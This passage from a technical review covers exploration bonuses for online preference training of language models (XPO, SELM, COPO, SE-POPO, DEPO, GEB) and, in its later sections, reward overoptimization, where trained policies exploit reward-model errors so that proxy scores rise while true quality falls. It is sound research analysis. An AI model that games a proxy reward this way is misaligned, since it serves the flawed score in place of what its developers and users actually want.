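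The experiment was also far from the theory. It used β = 0.1, where Proposition 2.1 gives no reason to expect passive exploration to fail. Both responses came from the current policy, which Xie and colleagues had warned against for small β. The bonus weight was 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third. At the start of training, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to each response's log-probability has magnitude β/2, or 0.05, which is 5,000 times that of the bonus. The bonus was therefore a very small change to the training loss, though it could still have had some effect, because it lowers both log-probabilities while DPO pushes them in opposite directions and its effects partly cancel.

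Zhang and colleagues tested SELM on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They split UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 comparisons across three rounds and used PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter ranking model, in place of people. They tuned the settings for DPO and reused them for SELM, which makes DPO a strong baseline. Cen and colleagues reported the same DPO figures as the baseline for VPO on Zephyr.

SELM raised Zephyr's AlpacaEval win rate by 16.2 points over the model before preference training. DPO alone raised it by 14.2 points, so most of the gain was not due to exploration. SELM was slightly behind DPO with both Zephyr and Llama in the second round, but after the third it led by 2.1 points with Zephyr and 1.5 with Llama. On MT-Bench, its leads were 0.15 and 0.07 out of 10, with scores averaged over three runs. SELM behaved much like DPO when α was 0.0001, and large values of α made it less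 effective.

### Counting how often a response has appeared

Unlike the bonuses in XPO and SELM, the bonus in an older approach to exploration measures how much data exists about an option. It is proportional to 1/√N for an option that the learner has tried N times. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts this bonus to DPO in a method called count-based online preference optimization (COPO).

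The COPO paper starts with rewards that are linear in known features. Taking the most favorable reward within a confidence region adds a term to the usual objective, and this term is large when the policy's responses have features that are rare in the data. The paper proves that regret over T iterations then grows no faster than √T, ignoring logarithms. If every prompt and response has a separate feature, the paper equates this term with the average of 1/√(N + λ) over the policy's responses, where N is the number of times the prompt and response appear in the data and λ is a small constant. The two are equal only for a policy that always gives the same response, and otherwise the average is larger. COPO adds this average, with weight α, to the DPO objective. The added term pulls the policy towards responses with low counts, whereas XPO only pushes it away from reference responses.

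A language model rarely writes the same long response twice, so COPO estimates counts with a small neural network and simulated coin flips instead of counting exact texts. Each time a response appears, the algorithm generates a random list of +1s and −1s and trains the network to predict the list from the language model's internal representation of the response. After one appearance, the network can learn the list exactly, and the average square of its entries is 1. After four appearances with four different lists, the best prediction is the average of the lists, whose entries have an average square of about 1/4. After N appearances, the average square is about 1/N, and its square root gives the bonus. Responses with similar representations get similar predictions, so they share their counts.

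Bai and colleagues used the same two models and the same small ranking model as the SELM experiments. Their AlpacaEval results, next to DPO and SELM figures identical to those in the SELM paper, are:

| Starting model | Round | DPO | SELM | COPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 1 | 20.53% | 20.52% | 26.43% |
| Zephyr-7B | 2 | 22.12% | 21.84% | 27.21% |
| Zephyr-7B | 3 | 22.19% | 24.25% | 26.91% |
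| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 | 30.89% | 31.09% | 33.68% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2 | 33.91% | 33.53% | 34.30% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3 | 33.17% | 34.67% | 35.54% |

These are the largest gains over DPO among the early methods, but they appear earlier than expected. Exploration should help by improving the data for later rounds. In the first round, all three methods train on responses from the same starting model, so they should perform about equally, as DPO and SELM do. But COPO already leads DPO in that round by 5.9 points with Zephyr and 2.8 with Llama, and both leads are smaller by the third round. Better coverage cannot explain a first-round lead, which could come from a direct effect of the bonus on training or from differences between the experimental setups.

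Zephyr's answers also became noticeably longer in COPO's last round, while its length-corrected win rate fell. Bai and colleagues suggest that the bonus may encourage longer answers because longer answers differ from earlier ones.

### Comparing against a stronger opponent

XPO's guarantee contains e^(2R_max) because comparing a response with a much worse one gives little information. Suppose two candidate responses have rewards 5 and 6 points higher than a reference response. People would prefer them to the reference 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, and telling these rates apart would take about 2,000 labels for each candidate. If people compared the two candidates directly, they would prefer the better one 73% of the time, and fewer than 20 labels would be enough to identify it.

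*Avoiding exp(R_max) Scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces SE-POPO, a method that trains in stages and replaces the opponent after each one. Within a stage, one response comes from the current policy and the other from a fixed opponent policy. The bonus favors policies with a high predicted chance of beating that opponent, rather than a high predicted reward. The policy that a stage produces becomes the next opponent. A stage can gain a fixed amount of reward even against a weak opponent, so about R_max stages are enough.

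The number of comparisons needed then grows as R_max⁷ instead of exponentially in R_max. For a reward range of 5, R_max⁷ is about 78,000, while the exponential factor for XPO is about 485 million, ignoring constants. The proof assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features and requires a KL penalty that shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

The full bonus requires new samples from the policy throughout training, which Chen and colleagues found too slow. Their practical version drops that part and adds

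α · σ(−β log(π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)))

to the quantity that training maximizes, where y′ is the opponent's response. This again makes previously sampled responses less likely. But the logistic function never exceeds 1, so the policy gains almost nothing by pushing a probability ever closer to zero, as it could with VPO or XPO.

In Chen and colleagues' tests with a Llama-3-8B model, the AlpacaEval win rate after three rounds was 36.10% for DPO, 38.23% for XPO and 40.12% for SE-POPO. They consider such benchmarks a poor guide because the judge differs from the model that labeled the training data, and they prefer to have the same model label the training data and judge the results. With that setup, the win rates against the starting model on new prompts from the training distribution were 72.4% for DPO, 73.0% for XPO and 73.3% for SE-POPO, so exploration added less than one point. Answers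 from XPO and SE-POPO were also about 4% longer than DPO's, which they attribute to the exploration bonus.

### Measuring novelty in the model's internal states

Some newer methods explicitly calculate the uncertainty for each response or pair. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), for example, adds a confidence bonus to the estimated reward and extends the theory to penalties other than KL. For language models, the main practical problem is finding features in which to measure uncertainty.

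In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025), Tuyls, Foster and colleagues took these features from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They used the features to reward novel solutions when training models on reasoning problems with correct answers, rather than on preferences. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, their version of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct did as well with 80 attempts per problem as a version trained by a standard method did with 256.

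*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEPO, which uses such features in preference training. DEPO averages a response's hidden states and compresses the result to 512 numbers. It represents a comparison by ψ, the difference between the two responses' features. Past comparisons are summed in a matrix V = λI + Σψψᵀ, and the uncertainty of a new comparison is proportional to √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ). With λ = 1 and ψ of length 1, the square root is 1 for a difference orthogonal to all those in the data and 0.1 after 99 comparisons with exactly that difference. DEPO adds the uncertainty to the predicted reward difference inside SE-POPO's bonus.

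After three rounds with a Llama-3-8B model, DEPO reached 41.56% on AlpacaEval, compared with 40.13% for a version of SE-POPO and 36.14% for DPO. Its comparisons were also spread more evenly over the possible features. A second test used programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with labels based on how many test cases each program passed. This avoids the risk that a judge model simply likes longer answers. Starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the share of problems solved at the first attempt was:

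| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.1% | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| DPO | 57.6% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| XPO | 58.4% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| DEPO | 62.5% | 18.8% | 9.7% |

The uncertainty measure probably did not produce these gains. To save time, Zhang, Tang and colleagues calculate the bonus on past pairs instead of new samples. The policy cannot change a past pair's uncertainty, which therefore only affects how strongly that pair's bonus influences the policy. With the default settings, a typical pair has an uncertainty of 0.02, which changes that influence by at most about 2%. A run with the uncertainty set to zero and everything else unchanged would show whether it matters.

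## Where exploration bonuses fail

VPO, XPO and SELM all base their bonuses on J*(r), the best score any policy could reach if r were the true reward. Li and colleagues, who ran the three-round comparison of VPO with DPO, prove that a bonus of this kind can have no effect. They argue that under the usual KL penalty, rewriting the reward in terms of the policy turns the bonus into a constant.

### A bonus that cancels out

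The proof starts from the best attainable score for a prompt, which is

J*(r) = β log Z(x), where Z(x) = E[exp(r(x, y)/β)] for y drawn from π_ref.

As in DPO, the next step replaces r(x, y) with β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) and drops the term β log Z(x), which cancels in every comparison. Then exp(r/β) is simply the ratio π/π_ref, and its average over reference responses is

Σ π_ref(y | x) · π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) = Σ π(y | x) = 1.

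The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the bonus is zero for every policy, and only the ordinary DPO loss remains.

The weak point is the dropped term, β log Z(x). It cancels when two responses are compared, but J* consists entirely of this term. Take again two equally likely responses with rewards of 1 and 0, at β = 1, for which J* is 0.62. Subtracting 0.62 from both rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, at 73% and 27%, but reduces J* to zero. The substitution subtracts the term for every policy, so J* is always zero.

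VPO rules it out by requiring the reward to average zero over the calibration policy's responses, but the proof omits this constraint. If the calibration policy always produces the second response, that response must have a reward of zero, so J* stays at 0.62. For a policy identical to the reference policy, J* is zero. The bonus therefore distinguishes between the two policies, so the result does not apply to VPO's objective. It does not apply to SELM either, because SELM subtracts the reward of a reference response.

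Li and colleagues also object that the rejected responses in VPO's experiments do not have an average reward of zero. But adding a constant to the reward can make the average zero for any set of responses.

The paper extends its result to penalties other than KL. For a divergence E[f(u)], where u = π/π_ref and the average is over reference responses, the same substitution turns the bonus into β · E[u f′(u) − f(u)]. For the Hellinger distance, a measure based on square roots of probabilities, this is the average of √u, up to constants. Suppose the reference policy produces two responses 99% and 1% of the time. The average is 1 for a policy that copies it and 0.77 for one that produces each response half the time, so the bonus favors the familiar response, which is the opposite of exploration. The bonus from the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's responses, has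 the same effect.

Li and colleagues include the chi-squared divergence in this result, but with that divergence the bonus has the opposite effect. With f(u) = (u − 1)², the bonus equals β times the chi-squared divergence itself. In the same example, the divergence is 0 for the policy that copies the reference and about 24 for the even split, so the bonus favors the rare response. The proof shows only that the bonus is stationary at the reference policy. A stationary point can be a minimum or a maximum, and for chi-squared the reference policy is the minimum.

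Fixing the level of the reward solves the problem for all these divergences. If the reward must average zero over the reference policy's responses, the reference policy scores exactly zero, because its penalty is also zero. J* is then at least zero, and it is positive whenever another policy scores above zero. The bonus therefore favors reward functions under which another policy scores higher than the reference policy.

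Li and colleagues concede that XPO, SELM and VPO, as implemented, count as optimistic. By their definition, a bonus is optimistic if it favors a response more strongly the less often earlier policies produced it, and in practice they use the reference policy in place of all the earlier ones. XPO's term qualifies because it most strongly discourages the responses that the reference policy produces most. The definition does not measure uncertainty directly, since a response that was rare at the start may have many labels by the third round. None of the three methods therefore uses the bonus that provably fails, but anyone who adapts them to a new divergence without fixing the level of the reward could introduce it.

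### The General Exploratory Bonus

Li and colleagues propose a remedy, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), which keeps the expression u f′(u) − f(u) but no longer ties u to the ratio π/π_ref. Instead, u can be almost any function that falls as π, the policy's probability for the response, rises. Under the KL penalty, the bonus becomes the average of u over reference responses. The paper tests three choices of u, which amount to −π, 1/π and arctanh(1 − π). XPO's bonus corresponds to −log π. All four make previously sampled responses less likely, but the strength of this effect depends on π in different ways. With −π the effect is constant, while with 1/π it weakens as π rises.

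The main test trained two models for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model providing the labels. The table gives win rates against the starting model on new prompts from the same source, all under the KL penalty:

| Method | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.42% | 73.11% |
| SELM | 77.56% | 74.19% |
| XPO | 79.71% | 72.40% |
| VPO | 78.57% | 71.61% |
| GEB, −π | 81.00% | 74.34% |
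| GEB, 1/π | 80.00% | 74.76% |
| GEB, arctanh(1 − π) | 79.71% | 74.98% |

The older bonuses do not consistently beat DPO. SELM is the worst method with Mistral but the best of the older three with Llama, while XPO beats DPO with Mistral and loses to it with Llama. All three new bonuses beat DPO with both models, but by at most 2.6 points, and Li and colleagues chose the best of several bonus weights.

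They also repeated the DPO and GEB runs five times. With Mistral, DPO averaged 77.5% and the new bonuses averaged 79.6% to 80.6%. With Llama, DPO averaged 72.9% and the new bonuses 73.9% to 74.6%. Five of these six differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. They did not repeat the SELM, XPO or VPO runs, and XPO's single result with Mistral equals that of one of the new bonuses. There is therefore fairly good evidence that GEB improves on DPO, but only weak evidence that it improves on XPO.

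Some of the gain may not come from exploration. The experiments applied the bonus only to rejected responses, so it also pushed the policy away from answers that had already lost a comparison. When Li and colleagues applied the −π bonus to all responses, the win rate with Mistral fell from 81.00% to 79.78%, which removed almost half of the lead over DPO. The new bonuses also hardly increased the variety of the sampled text. Distinct four-word sequences made up 84.2% of the total with DPO and between 84.2% and 84.5% with the new bonuses.

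A harder test, on mathematics problems, gives stronger evidence. Li and colleagues removed about 5,000 training problems that the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts. That left 12,000 problems for which the model seldom produced a correct answer. A program checked the answers, so the results do not depend on a judge model's taste. The table shows the share of test problems solved at least once in 16 attempts:

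| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.80% | 57.78% | 23.23% |
| GEB, −π | 92.80% | 64.59% | 28.23% |
| GEB, 1/π | 93.00% | 65.78% | 29.48% |
| GEB, arctanh | 92.80% | 64.59% | 29.38% |

The gains of 7 to 8 points on OlympiadBench are much larger than those in the chat test. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 6 points there amount to about two problems. DPO was the only baseline, so it is unclear whether XPO or SELM would have done as well.

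### Comparisons that miss the relevant uncertainty

Even when a bonus directs the policy toward the right uncertainty, the labels collected may not reduce it. A label gives information about the difference between two responses, so the choice of the second response matters as much as the first. Li and Yan demonstrate this failure with two examples, each with one prompt and three responses.

In the first example, response A has a reward of 1, while B and C have rewards of 0. The reference policy produces all three equally often. The calibration policy always produces A, so VPO's bonus measures how much a policy could improve on A. VPO draws both responses from the current policy, which starts as the reference policy.

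The first pair does not contain A with probability 4/9, in which case its label gives no information about how A compares with B or C. If training allows rewards between 0 and 1, the bonus is largest when A has a reward of 0 and the better of B and C has a reward of 1, and no label contradicts this. At β = 0.1, the next policy therefore produces A at most once in 22,000 samples. The next pair almost certainly consists of B and C again, so the mistake persists.

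Li and Yan prove that, for any bonus weight, VPO has at least a 16% chance of staying at least 0.5 below the best score for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the highest reward that training allows. In this example, that is about 11,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 243 million at β = 0.05, with one comparison per round. Pairs drawn from the reference policy would include A five times out of nine, so the bonus itself causes the failure here.

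The proof works only if the calibration policy produces the best response more than half the time. A calibration policy made up of rejected responses, as in VPO's online experiments, would rarely do so. The example shows that the choice of calibration policy can make VPO fail, but it isn't evidence that VPO usually fails.

One possible fix is to draw one response from the current policy and the other from the calibration policy, as XPO's theoretical version does with the reference policy as the fixed source. The second example shows the weakness of this approach. The best response has reward r_max, the second-best has r_max − 2, and a poor response has 0. The reference policy produces each of the first two with probability 1/κ and otherwise produces the poor one.

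With r_max = 8 and κ = 1,000, the reference policy produces the poor response 99.8% of the time. The best response beats the poor one in 99.97% of comparisons, and the second-best beats it in 99.75%. If both keep winning, training gives both the highest possible reward, and the policy produces them equally often. But people comparing the two directly would prefer the best one 88% of the time.

Li and Yan prove that this can continue for a number of rounds equal to the smaller of κ and exp(r_max)/2, which is 1,000 here. Their proof guarantees only a probability of 1/64 and a shortfall of 0.01, although the shortfall in this example would be about 0.93 at β = 0.1.

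Their remedy is to update the calibration policy each round. People compare a response from the latest policy with one from the policy before it, and the bonus measures the possible improvement over the latest policy instead of a fixed one. In the first example, a policy that produces only B and C becomes the new calibration policy. The most favorable reward function now ranks A highest, because A's advantage over B and C is unknown. The next policy produces A, and the next label compares A with B or C. In the second example, the policy soon moves to the two good responses, and people start comparing these with each other.

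For this method, Li and Yan prove that regret grows roughly as κ^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2)), multiplied by powers of r_max and of the number of responses. The bound has no exponential factor. At β = 0.1 the exponent of T is 0.52, barely worse than the usual 0.5, and κ^β is only 2 when κ is 1,000. But the proof treats every response as a separate option, so labels on one response give no information about similar ones. The bound therefore grows with the number of responses, which makes it useless for language, where that number is enormous. The paper is purely theoretical and does not test the method on a language model.

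### Large reward ranges

Comparisons with a poor response also explain why XPO's guarantee grows exponentially with the range of rewards, R_max. Chen and colleagues trace the problem to converting preferences into rewards. Labels give estimates of preference probabilities, and dividing an error in a probability by the slope of the logistic function gives the approximate error in reward. This slope shrinks exponentially as the difference in reward between the two responses grows. It is 0.25 for two equally good responses but only 0.0066 when their rewards differ by 5, so an error of 0.001 in the preference probability corresponds to a reward error of 0.004 in the first case and about 0.15 in the second.

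Their method, SE-POPO, avoids this. It replaces the opponent in stages and favors responses with a high predicted chance of beating the current one. When the opponent is good enough that a candidate's reward is at most 1 higher, the candidate's shortfall in reward, relative to the best response, is at most 20 · R_max times its shortfall in the chance of beating that opponent. This factor is proportional to R_max instead of exponential in it.

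Chen and colleagues also tested the choice of opponent, using iterative DPO without any bonus. When both responses came from the current policy, the win rate against the starting model was 86.95% after two rounds and 91.24% after three. When one response always came from the starting model, it was 86.83% and 89.44%. Fixing the opponent lowered the win rate by almost two points after three rounds, as Li and Yan's second example would suggest. The choice of opponent matters most when one answer is clearly right and the others are wrong, because preferences are then nearly certain and the reward range is large.

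### When greedy sampling is enough

All these remedies assume that training needs a bonus. Several results since 2024 suggest that, with a strong KL penalty, it often does not.

In standard reinforcement learning, the number of samples needed to get within ε of the best score grows as 1/ε². *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) proves that the number grows only as 1/ε with a KL penalty and a reference policy that covers the responses well. For the online setting, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) showed in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that an optimistic algorithm's regret grows with log T instead of √T. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* then obtained the same dependence on T without optimism, by training on the current reward estimate.

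The improvement comes from the shape of the KL-penalized score near its maximum. The best policy balances reward against the penalty, so a small departure from it lowers the score very little. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, β is 1, and their true rewards differ by 1. If training estimates the difference as 0.9, the resulting policy scores about 0.001 below the best. If the estimate is 0.95, the gap is about 0.00025, so halving the error divides the gap by four. The squared error of an estimate shrinks roughly as 1/t after t comparisons, and the sum of 1/t over T rounds grows as log T.

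This argument works only if ordinary sampling provides information about the responses that matter. The penalty guarantees this to some extent. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy can produce a response at most exp(1/β) times as often as the reference policy does. A response that the best policy would give half the time therefore cannot be arbitrarily rare at the start:

| β | Lowest possible probability under the reference policy | Average samples until it appears |
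|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6.8% | 15 |
| 0.2 | 0.34% | 300 |
| 0.1 | 0.0023% | 44,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.0000001% | 970 million |

When β is 0.5 or more, a handful of samples will include any response worth finding, so a bonus adds little. The penalty provides no useful guarantee once β falls to 0.1 or less, and penalties this weak are common in practice. Li and Yan cite best values of about 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The gap between the theoretical bounds also widens as β falls, because Zhao and colleagues' bound for optimistic exploration grows linearly in 1/β, while the bound for greedy sampling grows exponentially. Nobody has shown that the exponential factor is necessary for greedy sampling, and the greedy sampling paper leaves the question open.

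Its simulations used β = 1 and six possible responses. Greedy sampling learned at almost the same rate as optimism, with slightly higher total regret. The algorithm also differs slightly from passive exploration because it draws the second response in every pair from the reference policy, so the policy cannot eliminate other responses from its own training data.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, goes further by using a different measure of success, which ignores the policy's exact probabilities and counts only whether the reward model ranks the best response first. By this measure, greedy online training, which samples both responses from the current policy, has total regret that stays below a fixed limit however long training runs. The same result holds for online DPO. Once the errors in the reward estimate are smaller than the gap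 between the best response and the next best, the best response is ranked first and the remaining errors add no regret.

The result requires such a gap for every prompt and under every reward function that training could select. This condition is hard to meet in language, where a slight rewording of the best answer may be just as good. The limit can also be enormous. For pairwise comparisons, it contains a factor of exp(8B/β), where B is the largest absolute reward after subtracting the reference policy's average. With B = 0.5, this factor is about 55 at β = 1 but about 2 × 10¹⁷ at β = 0.1.

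In Kang's simulation, greedy training found the best of six responses for nearly every prompt within 100 comparisons, with β between 1/3 and 1. The reference policy gave each response a probability of 17%, so none of them was hard to find.

Even under a weak penalty, a bonus is unnecessary if the starting model often produces excellent answers. In the chat experiments, where DPO alone beat the starting model more than 70% of the time, bonuses raised scores by at most a few points and sometimes lowered them by a point or two. The largest gains came in the mathematics test from Li and colleagues, which left out the problems the starting model could readily solve.

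## Reward overoptimization and the limits of the KL penalty

An exploration bonus is designed to push the policy towards unfamiliar responses, but ordinary training can also do this unintentionally, because it favors whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it overrates. If no new labels correct these errors, true quality eventually falls while the estimated reward keeps rising. This is reward overoptimization, an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

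An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the mechanism. A model has three possible answers, which it gives 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 60% quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. Suppose that only the rare answer has this feature, at full strength, so that the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly and looks reliable on nearly all the data. The formula for the optimal policy then gives:

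| β | Share of the rare answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, training mostly shifts probability from the second answer to the first, which is a real improvement. Later, it shifts probability to the overrated answer. An error that adds the same constant to every score is harmless, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes.

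### Experiments with a gold reward model

Measuring true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people, which let them score results as often as they liked. The gold model labeled 100,000 comparisons. They trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy.

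They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their curves peaked later and higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

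More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, unlike training on the same ones four times. The KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

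DPO also overoptimizes, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize online posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β each, and GPT-4 compared the summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and the reinforcement learning formula above fitted them well. With a weak penalty, performance often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. Overoptimization was milder with IPO and in larger models. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons was almost unrelated to the win rate.

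### Measurements on newer models

The problem persists with newer and larger models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied creative writing with a 32-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The judges chose between pairs of new stories during online DPO. In one run, the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, and the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing. The policy's Elo rating under the gold model peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would beat the final one about 85% of the time. A policy trained with a version of the same judge that had not been fine-tuned finished higher, at 542, even though fine-tuning had raised the judge's accuracy on held-out pairs from about 60% to 83%.

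A more accurate judge is therefore not always better to train against. In a separate test, training against a judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than training against a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. Accuracy is averaged over a fixed set of pairs, which may contain responses that the trained policy no longer produces. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the judge needs to be accurate among the best responses, because training moves the policy toward them.

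Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can safely move with a given amount of data. In their model, the rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy with KL divergence K can then raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). The data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others, and even the best of 2M random responses is only about σ√(2 log(2M)) above average. Together, these limits cap the gain at

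σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise the cap and risks overoptimization. The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, a gain of 37% for 500 times as much data.

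Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold score grew roughly with √(log M), which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when labels were noise-free. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well. They selected or reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy, so the rule for the KL budget still needs testing in real training.

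Fresh labels are another remedy. If training covers the same distance d in k stages, with a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a gain of b · d · log k, provided a and b stay the same. But updates do not remove the problem. In an experiment with Qwen3-8B in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model that returned only a score became overoptimized within 200 training steps and again after every update.

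### How reward errors grow as the policy moves

A reward model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about the responses that training favors. Suppose it scores one response 1 too high and every other response correctly. If the reference policy gives that response 1% of the time, the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is only 0.1. For a policy that always gives that response, the error is 1.

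Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure this effect with the coverage coefficient

C(π) = E[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] for y drawn from π.

C(π) is 1 for the reference policy and 100 for the policy that always gives the overrated response. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the average error under π is at most ε · √C(π), where ε is the root-mean-square error on reference responses. In the example, the average error equals this bound, since 0.1 × √100 = 1.

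This coefficient leads to two kinds of guarantee. Under single-policy concentrability, the number of comparisons needed to do as well as a chosen policy depends only on how well the data cover that policy, whereas under all-policy concentrability it depends on the worst-covered policy that training could return. Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs data covering every policy it might return, which is an all-policy condition.

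A single-policy guarantee shows that a method is robust, because gaps elsewhere in the data cannot ruin the result. The guarantee applies to every comparison policy, including the reference policy, whose coefficient is 1, so with a reasonable amount of data, training cannot leave the model much worse than it started. An all-policy guarantee does not give this protection if even one candidate policy favors responses missing from the data.

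Huang and colleagues give an example in which DPO fails although the data contain a good answer. With 1,000 comparisons, it looks like this:

| Answer | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Mistaken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare, good | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare, bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |
| Common, bad | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |

There is a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. The true rewards and the mistaken estimate then fit the data equally well, and training may produce the mistaken one. At β = 0.1, the resulting policy gives the bad rare answer 13% of the time and earns an average true reward of 0.43. At β = 0.05, it gives that answer 96% of the time and earns 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy. Always giving the familiar answer, which appears about 1,000 times in the data, would earn 0.5. A larger β prevents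 this failure here, but it also limits how much the policy can improve when the estimate is right. In a more elaborate example, Huang and colleagues prove that no value of β solves the problem for DPO.

### Why the KL penalty is weak

The KL penalty still lets the optimal policy raise a response's probability by a factor of up to exp(R/β), where R is the range of the rewards. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. Adding a chi-squared penalty lowers the limit to roughly 1 + R/β, or 11 for the same values.

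The KL divergence allows such large increases because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the coverage coefficient averages the ratio itself. Suppose all responses are equally good, but the reward model overrates one of them by 0.7 and scores the rest correctly. If the reference policy gives the overrated response once in 1,000 times, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives it 52% of the time. The KL divergence is only 2.9, but the coverage coefficient is 274, so the average reward error could be almost 17 times as large as on reference responses.

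A strong KL penalty can lose more quality than it protects. Raychev and colleagues tried five values of β with a judge that answered without written reasoning, and the weakest penalty gave the best stories according to the gold model. The peak rating was about 1,122 at β = 0.002 but below 400 at β = 0.1. The runs were short, so a penalty this weak might not remain safe in longer training.

### Heavy-tailed errors

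The factor exp(R/β) is finite because the rewards are bounded. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* what can happen without a bound. They treat the reward model's score as true quality plus an error and consider how often the error is extreme. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct), and light-tailed otherwise.

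If scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no KL divergence from it. The proof uses a policy that scores above t with probability c/t, which adds at least about c to the average score. Suppose the reference policy scores above t with probability 1/t³, and let c = 10, so that the average rises by at least about 10 for any large t. With t = 1,000, the new policy scores above t in 1% of responses, and the KL divergence is 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, it does so in one of every 100,000 responses, and the KL divergence is 0.0003. If the tail were exponential, the KL divergence would stay near 10 however large t was.

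If true quality is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy also has almost the same true quality. An enormous reward score for such a policy therefore reflects only error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that policies with this problem exist, but not that training will find them. A bounded reward rules them out.

They also prove that weakening the KL penalty makes true quality grow without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. Both reward models they tested, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, looked mostly light-tailed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found only modest scores, and the sequences were so improbable that producing one of them 1% of the time would add 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

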